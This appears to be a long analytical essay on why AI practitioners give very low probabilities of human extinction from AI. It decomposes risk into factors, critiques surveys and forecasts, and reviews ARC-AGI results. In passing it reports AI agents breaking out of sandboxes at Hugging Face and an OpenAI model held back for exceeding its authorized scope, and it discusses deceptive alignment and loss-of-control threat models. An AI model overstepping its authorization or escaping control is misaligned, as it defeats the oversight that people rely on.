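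LeCun could say that the result confirms what he said in 2023, when he called language models intrinsically unsafe and predicted that developers would abandon them. This would fit his case for objective-driven AI, but he would have to give up the claim that the agents only follow instructions, and his confidence would depend on a design that is still unproven.

The decision also supports his belief in iteration. OpenAI tested a model, found a fault and held back a product it had planned to sell, which is what he says engineers do. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The release alone doesn't establish that the fault was fixed, but if that model reliably stays within its authorized scope, the episode will be a good example of engineers correcting a dangerous fault before release.

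OpenAI's cautious decision may not generalize far. It came two months after a very public failure, and a company under less scrutiny might have released the model. Shelving a product also doesn't prevent its developer from running it internally, and the July break-in began with internal use. Testing for faults also offers little protection against deceptive alignment.

The events of 2026 are therefore better evidence that developers can correct faults than that they will prevent them. This supports some optimism about systems whose failures people can survive. But to put the risk from more powerful systems below 0.01%, LeCun has to trust the industry to contain them the first time, even though he disparages its grasp of basic security.

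## Two different routes to the same low number

A practitioner can reach a very low estimate of extinction risk by trusting engineers to keep AI under control (controllability optimism). Another can reach it by doubting that anybody will build AI able to overpower humanity this century (capability skepticism), in which case it hardly matters whether people could control it. The two views depend on different evidence, so the same news should affect them differently.

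The difference is easiest to see if you write the estimate as a product of three factors:

chance of extinction = B × L × E

B is the chance that by 2100 somebody builds AI able to overpower humanity. L is the chance that people lose control of that AI if somebody builds it. E is the chance that humanity dies out if people lose control. The table shows two invented practitioners and how new evidence would affect each one's estimates.

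| | B | L | E | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic at first | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09% |
| Optimist at first | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09% |
| Skeptic, if evidence puts B at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.1% |
| Optimist, if evidence puts B at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09% |
| Skeptic, if evidence puts L at 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09% |
| Optimist, if evidence puts L at 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7% |

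The skeptic and the optimist both start at about 1 in 1,100. Evidence that such AI is coming would raise the skeptic's estimate ninetyfold, but the optimist already expected it and wouldn't change theirs. Only the optimist would respond to evidence that people would lose control, with a thirtyfold increase, because the skeptic already had L at 0.3. With both kinds of evidence, the skeptic would be at 8.1% and the optimist at 2.7%, and they would disagree only about E.

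You could tell these two people apart by asking how likely extinction would be if someone did build such AI. The skeptic would say 9% and the optimist 0.1%. They would appear to agree in a survey that measured only the overall probability.

No single event of 2026 justifies changes as large as those in the table. The FrontierMath scores are evidence about B, and the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence about L, but both involve systems far weaker than the ones the formula describes.

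### Which factor each argument lowers

The main figures use arguments that bear on different factors, and several of them use more than one.

| Practitioner | Factor | Argument in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | B | People mistake performance on one task for general competence |
| Dettmers | B | Chips have nearly stopped improving |
| Ng | B, in the near term | It's too early to do useful work on the problem |
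| Belrose and Pope | L | Developers can adjust every weight in a model |
| Barak and Edelman | L | People with narrow AI tools can hold their own against an AI with long-term goals |
| Developer of 15.ai | L | People will always find ways to intervene |
| Chollet | B and L | AI improves gradually, so it arrives later and people have time to correct it |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | B and L | AI has to learn from real use, which slows it down and exposes its faults |
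| Mitchell | B and L | Human-level AI takes more than computing power, and a truly intelligent system would understand what people want |
| LeCun | B and L | Language models are a dead end, and engineers can make their successors safe |
| Xing | E | A pathogen that could kill everyone is very hard to make |

Booch isn't in the table because his comparison with oxygen molecules doesn't show which factor he considers small. LeCun has made a similar comparison. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he said any guess at p(doom) is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone could say that for either of the invented practitioners' reasons.

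Most arguments about B concern when powerful AI will arrive, and few extend to 2100. Even Dettmers's claim that AGI will not happen is compatible with dangerous systems that can't do physical work. Skeptics like the invented one, who gives powerful AI a 1% chance of arriving this century, may therefore be rarer than public debate suggests. Practitioners who expect powerful AI to arrive late, but still before 2100, need a low L or a low E to keep their estimates below 1%.

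*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, also suggests that doubts about today's methods needn't mean a low B. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", so at least 31% agreed with neither statement.

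35% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, and 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. People who agreed with these statements also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Field calls this cluster of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool". Agreement that AGI is too far away was also strongly correlated with other beliefs in the survey, so the same people probably often doubt AI's capabilities and believe it can be controlled.

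The AI safety researchers disagreed with the academics about both factors. On a five-point scale of agreement, they averaged 1.9 on whether AGI is too far away and 1.3 on the off switch, while academics averaged 3.2 and 2.9. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, and about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

Philosophers have also questioned the case for a high L. Bengio's point that self-preservation helps with almost any goal is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of this idea, which its leading defenses, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, don't establish. If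 he is right, pessimists lose an important reason for a high L. Optimists still need evidence that control is reliable to put L at 0.01, because the failure of one argument for danger doesn't provide it.

### LeCun's two arguments cover different systems

LeCun's B for the whole century is probably high, although he is often called a skeptic about AI's capabilities. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he predicted human-level AI within about ten years, according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Yann LeCun* (2026). Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports a forecast of five to ten years from another session.

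He thinks this will take several conceptual breakthroughs, but even if his timeline is off by decades, human-level AI could still arrive before 2100. He might also believe that AI smarter than people couldn't overpower them, which would lower B. But if his B is 0.9, an estimate below 0.01% requires L × E to be less than about 1 in 9,000. If E is 0.1, then L, the chance that people lose control, must be less than about 1 in 900.

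His doubts about language models don't lower that figure, because they are about which design will succeed. According to 박, he also said in Seoul, where he compared AI with jets, that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, but that claim is only about the present.

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says that even if AI systems become better than people at research, "we will still be their boss". He compares scientists and their AI systems to a PhD advisor and a student, except that the student is supposed to become independent eventually. At Davos he used the example of politicians, whose staff are often smarter than they are. These comparisons show that people can direct someone more intelligent. But a politician's staff need their salaries and can go to prison, so their obedience is weak evidence that machines would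 obey. LeCun's case for a low L depends on the guardrails he wants to build into objective-driven AI.

He doesn't claim that language models have such guardrails. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said the systems he wants would be "controllable and safe by design", whereas language models rely on fine-tuning. At Davos he called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster". In a lecture at Brown, he said that producing an action without being able to predict its consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026).

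LeCun therefore seems to combine a low B with a high L for language models, and a high B with a low L for their successors. If somebody with these views used the invented skeptic's figures for language models and the optimist's for the successors, the two risks would add up to about 0.18%, twice what either practitioner started with. If language models turned out to be powerful enough after all, with B at 0.9, the total would rise to about 8.2%. The successors' guardrails wouldn't reduce this added risk, because the language models wouldn't have them.

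LeCun could avoid this problem if developers abandoned language models before they became that powerful. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reports his prediction that the industry will recognize the need for a new approach by early 2027. If he is right, the risk from language models will matter less, and his estimate will depend almost entirely on whether the guardrails work.

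### When a second argument is a real backup

Using two arguments can be good engineering practice, just as an airliner has more than one engine so that it can keep flying if one fails. Suppose a practitioner has separate reasons to put both B and L at 0.01 for every kind of AI system, with E at 0.1. The estimate is then 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. If the argument about B fails and B rises to 0.9, the estimate is still only 0.09%. If the argument about L fails instead and L rises to 0.3, it is 0.03%. In either case, the practitioner can still reasonably consider extinction very unlikely.

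But the number should still change a lot, by a factor of ninety in the first case and thirty in the second. If it stays the same, the lost argument may never have contributed to it, or the person may have become more confident in the other argument without new evidence, adjusting their confidence to fit the conclusion. An observer can't detect this from statements such as LeCun's remark, in his interview with Forlini, that he isn't worried "at all" about extinction, because nobody can tell whether that level of worry has gone up or down by a factor of ninety.

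Keeping the conclusion can also be reasonable if the supposed counterevidence is weak. LeCun blames the break-in at Hugging Face on bad sandboxes. If that were the whole explanation, he would have little reason to raise L for better-designed systems. Practitioners could make such judgments easier to trust by stating B and L separately and saying in advance which results would raise each one.

### What the product leaves out

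Multiplying the factors is correct only if L is the chance of losing control given that somebody builds such AI, but people can easily estimate L for a typical future instead. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to slow and fast AI progress. With slow progress, B is 0.1 and L is 0.02. With fast progress, B is 0.9 and L is 0.3, because engineers have less time to work on safety. Averaging each factor separately gives a B of 0.5 and an L of 0.16, so B × L is 8%. The correct method is to multiply within each scenario first, which gives 0.2% and 27%, and then average the results, which gives 13.6%. The 8% is too low because most futures with powerful AI are fast ones, where L is higher.

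For the same reason, the invented optimist shouldn't always ignore news about B. If unexpectedly fast progress also raised L from 0.01 to 0.03, the optimist's estimate would triple. Fast progress could instead lower the estimate if more capable AI helped engineers control its successors.

Splitting an argument into many steps can also make the result too low. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power cause an existential catastrophe by 2070:

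0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

The first two figures are the chances that people can build capable AI agents that make plans and understand power, and that people have strong incentives to do so. The third is the chance that making such agents safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. The last three are the chances that the agents cause enormous damage, that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment of humanity, and that this is an existential catastrophe. A shorter three-step version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also came to about 5%. This agreement is a weak check, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. Low and high values for the six steps gave results from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

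Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the result. If ten steps each deserve 95%, their product is 60%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 80% gets 11%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post, adds that such an estimate can look convincing because people tend to find moderate probabilities reasonable. The error can also make a risk look too high. Someone who lists ten independent routes to extinction and gives each a 5% chance gets 40%, but if each deserves only 1%, the total is just under 10%.

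Using only three factors makes it harder to reach a tiny number without noticing. Their product can fall below 0.01% only if at least one of them is under 5%, which is a strong claim that needs defending. With twelve factors, the product could be that low even if each factor were as high as 46%.

The product also leaves out catastrophes that don't require AI able to overpower humanity, such as a pandemic that people engineer with weaker systems. Xing's argument about pathogens applies here too. Carlsmith also excludes cases in which AI gives the wrong people power, so his 5% isn't a total for all AI risk. If the omitted routes to extinction added 0.05 percentage points, both invented practitioners' estimates would rise from 0.09% to 0.14%. That addition alone would be five times LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%.

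Someone can give a low estimate of extinction and still think it more likely that people survive but permanently lose control. The chance of losing control at all, B × L, is 0.3% for the skeptic and 0.9% for the optimist. If the loss were always permanent, the optimist would consider lasting disempowerment three times as likely as the skeptic does, even though both give the same probability of extinction.

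## Why some practitioners refuse to give a probability

A formula such as B × L × E is useful only if somebody can estimate the factors, and several well-known practitioners doubt that anybody can. Their objection became political in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation brought p(doom) figures to the attention of lawmakers and investors, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes. Some of the experts who refuse to give a number do not think the risk is tiny.

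Narayanan and Kapoor made the most thorough case against these numbers in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They still listed it among their newsletter's foundational essays in September 2026. They object to governments relying on extinction forecasts, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, which a number alone doesn't provide. They don't mind the forecasts as academic research or as something companies use privately.

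### Nothing to count and no theory to apply

Most risk estimates come from counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

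The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably yield a very low chance of extinction, but only for current AI. The count wouldn't help estimate the risk from future AI, and practitioners who reason from the systems they have worked on face the same problem.

Forecasters can sometimes use a good theory in place of a long record of past events. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation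 as a human brain, but this assumption is far shakier than the physics of asteroids and doesn't address loss of control.

This objection applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. When LeCun compares AI with an asteroid, for example, he compares a guess about AI with a calculation about asteroids. The objection is weaker for B than for L and E. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, and those forecasts bear on B. There is much less evidence about L and E, which concern what happens once somebody has built a system unlike any that exists.

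### Guesses that are hard to check

The remaining kind is subjective probability, which measures how strongly someone believes something. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that the theory only requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives extinction 10% and survival 90% is consistent, and so is someone who gives them 0.01% and 99.99%.

The guesses vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, which is low by the definition used here. The participants had a financial incentive to persuade each other and spent months trying, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.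 They conclude that these forecasters had no special knowledge that made their hunches more credible than other people's.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good track record is weak evidence for a guess about a rare event that the forecaster can't explain. Forecaster F always reports an event's true probability. Forecaster G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If F and G forecast different events, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which uses the squared error, they would each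 need about a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor call such overestimates "simply empirically undetectable", which goes too far. Forecasting tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions, which cancels out much of the luck. If F and G answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with either score, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. A cruder check takes even fewer. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. The same check on estimates of 0.01% would take 30,000 events.

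Skill at forecasting other events may not carry over to extinction. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. Tournament organizers can avoid the long wait for results by rewarding forecasters who predict each other's forecasts well. This method has worked for questions about Covid-19 policies, but it can't supply evidence if none of the forecasters has any.

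Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They say a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. Forecasters judged by the logarithmic score also have a reason to err on the high side, since giving 0% to something that then happens brings an infinite penalty.

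They leave out reasons why people might underestimate the risk, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That rule is defensible in a debate about restrictions, but it doesn't help estimate the risk. Selection can also lead people to underestimate the risk, because engineers who come to fear their own work may quit, as Coxon did, while the calmer ones stay.

### What a survey answer measures

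Averaging many guesses gives a more accurate estimate only if their errors differ. If most respondents share a bias and none has good evidence, the average will be biased too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' opinions.

The AI Impacts surveys are open to this criticism. The 2023 median of 5% came from only about one in seven of the invited researchers. If everyone who didn't respond would have answered 0%, then fewer than one in ten of those invited could hold a estimate of 5% or more. That much agreement among nonrespondents is unlikely, but the survey can't rule it out.

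AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by giving different people different versions of a question. The median answer to its extinction question was 5% or 10%, depending on the version, and wording affected forecasts of AI's abilities even more. In 2023, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead of every task, that date moved to 2116. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, the two dates should have been close.

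The medians of 5% and 10% are also round numbers, which suggests that many respondents pick from a short list of familiar figures. Few of those figures are below 1%, so a researcher who thinks the risk is very small but not zero might write 1% without meaning exactly one in a hundred.

People can also misjudge a probability when they read one. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimistic, which would put their cutoff near 0.015%.

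A clearly worded forecast may still not be useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. But they didn't think people could learn much about AI's effects on the world from such exams.

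These problems are a good reason not to care whether a survey's median is 5% or 10%, but they give little support to LeCun's figure of 0.01%. His figure is 500 times lower than 5%, while the wording of the extinction question changed the median only twofold.

### Refusals on other grounds

Michael I. Jordan objects to the subject itself. When Cerf suggested that Jordan considers superintelligence an absurd concept, Jordan answered that it was "not absurd" but a science-fiction term. He summarizes Hinton's reasoning in four steps: we have figured out how the brain works, we can reproduce it in silicon, we can make as many copies as we like, and what the copies learn will add up to superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

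If Jordan is right that superintelligence belongs to fiction, its arrival isn't a clear event that a forecaster can assign a probability to. But extinction is, since there will either be people in 2100 or not, and AI wouldn't have to match anyone's idea of superintelligence to cause it. Jordan also thinks that letting extinction dominate the debate is very harmful, including to young people. That may be a good reason not to volunteer a probability, but it doesn't affect what the probability should be.

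He also appeals to practical experience, saying that many of the young people at AI companies who worry about extinction aren't really engineers and have never developed products for real customers. This describes Coxon poorly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), who also rejects Coxon's warning, notes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

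In a remark quoted at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Melanie Mitchell complains that the AI field applies words such as "understanding" to computer processing that is very unlike human thought. A forecaster misled by such words could expect an AI system to have human motives. This is a reason to distrust some forecasts, but not to reject forecasting altogether.

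Thomas Dietterich's refusal was narrower still. He objected to the slant of one survey, and he might have answered a better one.

The same Los Angeles Times column quotes Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organization RAND. He isn't a practitioner in the sense used here. He calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. In 2025 he and his colleagues examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome major obstacles, but that the threat "cannot be ruled out". The column's conclusion that AI is not poised to extinguish humankind is firmer than theirs.

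### What a decision implies

Someone who refuses to state a probability still has to act as if they had one. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve a possible loss of 1,000 units. If the loss has probability p, the measure saves 500p units on average. Someone who rejects the measure as not worth its cost is treating 500p as less than 1, and therefore p as less than 0.2%.

More generally, if the measure costs c and removes a fraction f of a possible loss M, rejecting it on these grounds implies that

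p < c / (f × M)

This limit is often too high to reveal much about a person's estimate. If the same measure cost 100 units, someone who thought the loss had a 19% probability could consistently reject it, so opposing an expensive pause in AI development doesn't require a low estimate. Doubts about whether the measure works also raise the limit. If the measure has only a one in ten chance of halving the loss, f falls to 0.05 and the limit at the original cost rises to 2%.

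If someone opposes a measure because they expect it to backfire, their opposition implies no limit on how likely they think extinction is. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their essay in AI Snake Oil, as their newsletter was then called, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident that restrictions would make the risk worse if nobody can estimate it. The objection is fair. Their belief might be correct, but it is also a forecast about existential risk, and they hadn't yet argued for it in that essay.

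Someone who finds a single figure too precise can give a range. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but he preferred to show the whole spread of results because some uncertainties cover several orders of magnitude.

A range describes uncertainty better than a single number does, but it makes a low estimate harder to defend. Suppose you can't decide between 0.01% and 10% and give them even odds. Your overall probability is the average, about 5%, which comes almost entirely from the upper figure. Even if you gave the 10% figure only one chance in ten of being right, your overall probability would be about 1%. A person who has no idea therefore can't also hold a low estimate, because getting below 1% requires being fairly sure that the people with high estimates are wrong.

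Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the even odds are just another guess. That's true, but their uncertainty still doesn't support a low estimate.

A reader's comment below their essay raises a different difficulty. The chance that an asteroid wipes us out depends on whether people try to deflect it, but astronomers can calculate the risk if nobody tries and then estimate how much trying would help. AI has no equally clear starting point, because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell better products. One person may therefore say 10% assuming that nobody takes extra precautions, while another says 1% assuming that everyone does. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless here. A more modest conclusion is that p(doom) alone isn't enough for a government, which needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk.

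### Policies that don't depend on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of estimates. The table shows when this is possible. It again assumes a loss of 1,000 units and gives the total expected cost, which is the cost of the measure plus the average remaining loss.

| Policy | Price | Share of the risk removed | Total if the risk is 0.01% | Total if the risk is 10% |
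|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | None | 0.1 | 100 |
| Cheap measure | 1 | Half | 1.05 | 51 |
| Costly restriction | 30 | Nine tenths | 30.01 | 40 |

A government could adopt the less burdensome measure without settling the argument about p(doom), since it wastes about 1 unit if the risk is tiny and saves 49 if the risk is high. But to choose between that measure and the restriction, it has to decide whether the risk is above about 7%. Practitioners who refuse to give numbers can therefore support many precautions consistently, but their approach can't settle the dispute over a pause, where people most often quote probabilities.

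Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter test, under which a policy should do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". The cheap measure fails because it costs 1 unit and, at a risk of 0.01%, prevents an average loss of only 0.05 units. By the same reasoning, nobody would insure a house, since insurance is a waste of money if the house doesn't burn down. Measures pass only if they have other benefits, as better computer security does. The test therefore leads to much the same decisions as a near-zero estimate would, without anyone having to defend that estimate. Englander suggested a fairer version, in which policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

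In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience, which means many separate defenses throughout society. They argue that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single barrier, and they expect rivals to match leading models within months. They are wary of measures that are imposed before there is evidence of harm, burden AI companies rather than the people who misuse AI, or bypass normal lawmaking. They have few objections to voluntary testing before a model's release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

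This supplies some of the reasoning Englander had found missing. But it mainly concerns people who misuse AI. It gives less reason to think restrictions would backfire if the danger came from a system its developer couldn't control.

### Which of them hold low estimates

Of the practitioners who give no number, Jordan is the most likely to hold a low estimate. He rejects every step of Hinton's argument and considers the fear of extinction science fiction, which he probably wouldn't do if he put the risk at several percent. But this is an inference, because he hasn't ruled out other routes to extinction or mentioned a date.

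Mitchell's position is less clear. At the Munk Debate she argued that AI research does not pose an existential threat, so she presumably thinks the risk is small. But a person could take that side with a probability of 0.01%, which is a low estimate, or 2%, which is not. Dietterich's refusal to fill in a questionnaire isn't evidence about his own probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't belong among the practitioners who think AI extinction is very unlikely. When they published "AI as Normal Technology" in AI Snake Oil, they wrote that they were describing the median outcome, which can be benign even if one future in ten ends in disaster. They say that if they trusted any figures, they would trust the superforecasters', which are mostly below 1%, and that even these may be vast overestimates. But they add that nobody can know. In 2026 Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in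 *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about" and that he was glad people were researching them.

Commentators who don't build AI can also reject probability estimates while taking the danger seriously. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk of AI killing humanity "completely unquantifiable" but warns that dismissing people's fears completely would be unwise.

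Marcus, by contrast, makes a forecast without giving a number. He says that AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030, which implies a very low probability for that period. Anyone can check the forecast when the date arrives, but it doesn't cover the remaining seventy years of the century.

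## What skeptical practitioners changed after the reasoning models

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, gave many skeptical practitioners reason to revise their claims about what AI can do, whether they put the risk of extinction near zero or declined to estimate it. A person can change their mind about what existing systems can do, how soon more powerful ones will arrive, or how dangerous those will be. A programmer who starts to trust coding agents hasn't necessarily become more worried about extinction, though news coverage tends not to separate these changes.

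### Puzzles designed to resist memorization

Much of the argument has centered on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests by Chollet, who argued against an intelligence explosion in 2017. He released the first test in 2019 with a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a high exam score is weak evidence of intelligence if the system was trained on thousands of similar exams.

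Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, up to 30 cells on a side. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the test taker has to apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects hold together and shapes can be symmetrical. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old ones shouldn't help, and it gives too few examples for the statistical pattern-matching that language models usually depend on. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains this design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its report on the latest test, and keeps the official test puzzles private.

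ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle, so that people need about five minutes. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced the puzzles with small games.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
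| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Leading model | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 cost about $26 per puzzle, while a person would do one for $5. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle. OpenAI had also trained it on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. A year later, prices were much lower. ARC Prize reported that Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on the harder test at $2.20 per puzzle, and that a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%.

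Even if a test is hard to memorize, a model can train for it by practicing on millions of similar model-generated puzzles with checked answers. The foundation believes that this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. As evidence it cites Gemini 3, which matched numbers to colors correctly while reasoning about a puzzle, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its color code. Engineers can therefore reasonably distrust the rise to 92.5%, which probably reflects a good deal of practice at this kind of puzzle.

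### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the goal or the rules. The player has to experiment to learn how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The private games differ by design from the public ones, so the kind of practice that spoiled the earlier tests helps less, though a company could still train on games it invents itself.

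The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. This means at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it the first time they saw it, so a typical person might well fail some of them.

The scoring rewards efficiency as well as winning. If the human benchmark for a level is h actions and the AI needs a actions, the AI's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a cap on the bonus for beating the benchmark. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the benchmark gets 1%. Later levels also count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warns that this makes the scores incomparable with those on the earlier tests.

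The scoring also makes progress look more sudden than it is. A model that cleared only the first level of every game, using five times the benchmark number of actions, would score under 0.3%. A model that cleared every level with 26% more actions than the benchmark would score about 63%. Models could therefore improve a lot while their scores stayed below 1%. But ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores below 0.5% for the leading models in May 2026, and the rise to 62.7% by September required a very large real gain, even allowing for the scoring.

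Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects, while the second also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. ARC Prize also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, presumably with the second harness, since such efficiency would be hard to reconcile with a score of 62.7%.

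Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize also revised five metrics after the launch. Her title is accurate for the 99.9% score but not for the 62.7%, which Astra got on the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare different developers' models. The choice of harness had already caused a dispute that summer. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup left out the same two features, and showed an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finishing a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Chollet replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a harness custom-made for the test is off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair. By that rule, Astra's higher score is fair too.

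### Chollet

In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because language models had drawn attention away from other ideas. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) republished the remark in October 2026, a month after Astra's results. The remark is still worth reading as an argument, but it predates every reasoning model and is a poor guide to what Chollet has thought since.

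He changed his mind about capability within six months. When o3's results came out in December 2024, he called the model "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that all intuitions about what AI can do would need updating. He saw an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs, from which a prompt fetches the one that fits. In his view, such models failed his puzzles because they can't combine stored programs into a new one when none of them fits. He guessed that o3 does combine them, by searching through many possible chains of reasoning for one that solves the problem.

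He still thought that making the same models bigger wasn't enough. He argued that nobody could have got o3's score by spending more on GPT-4, and that further progress would take new ideas. The foundation's later results support his view of scaling, since language models without the reasoning step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. He also said that o3 wasn't AGI, because it failed some very easy puzzles.

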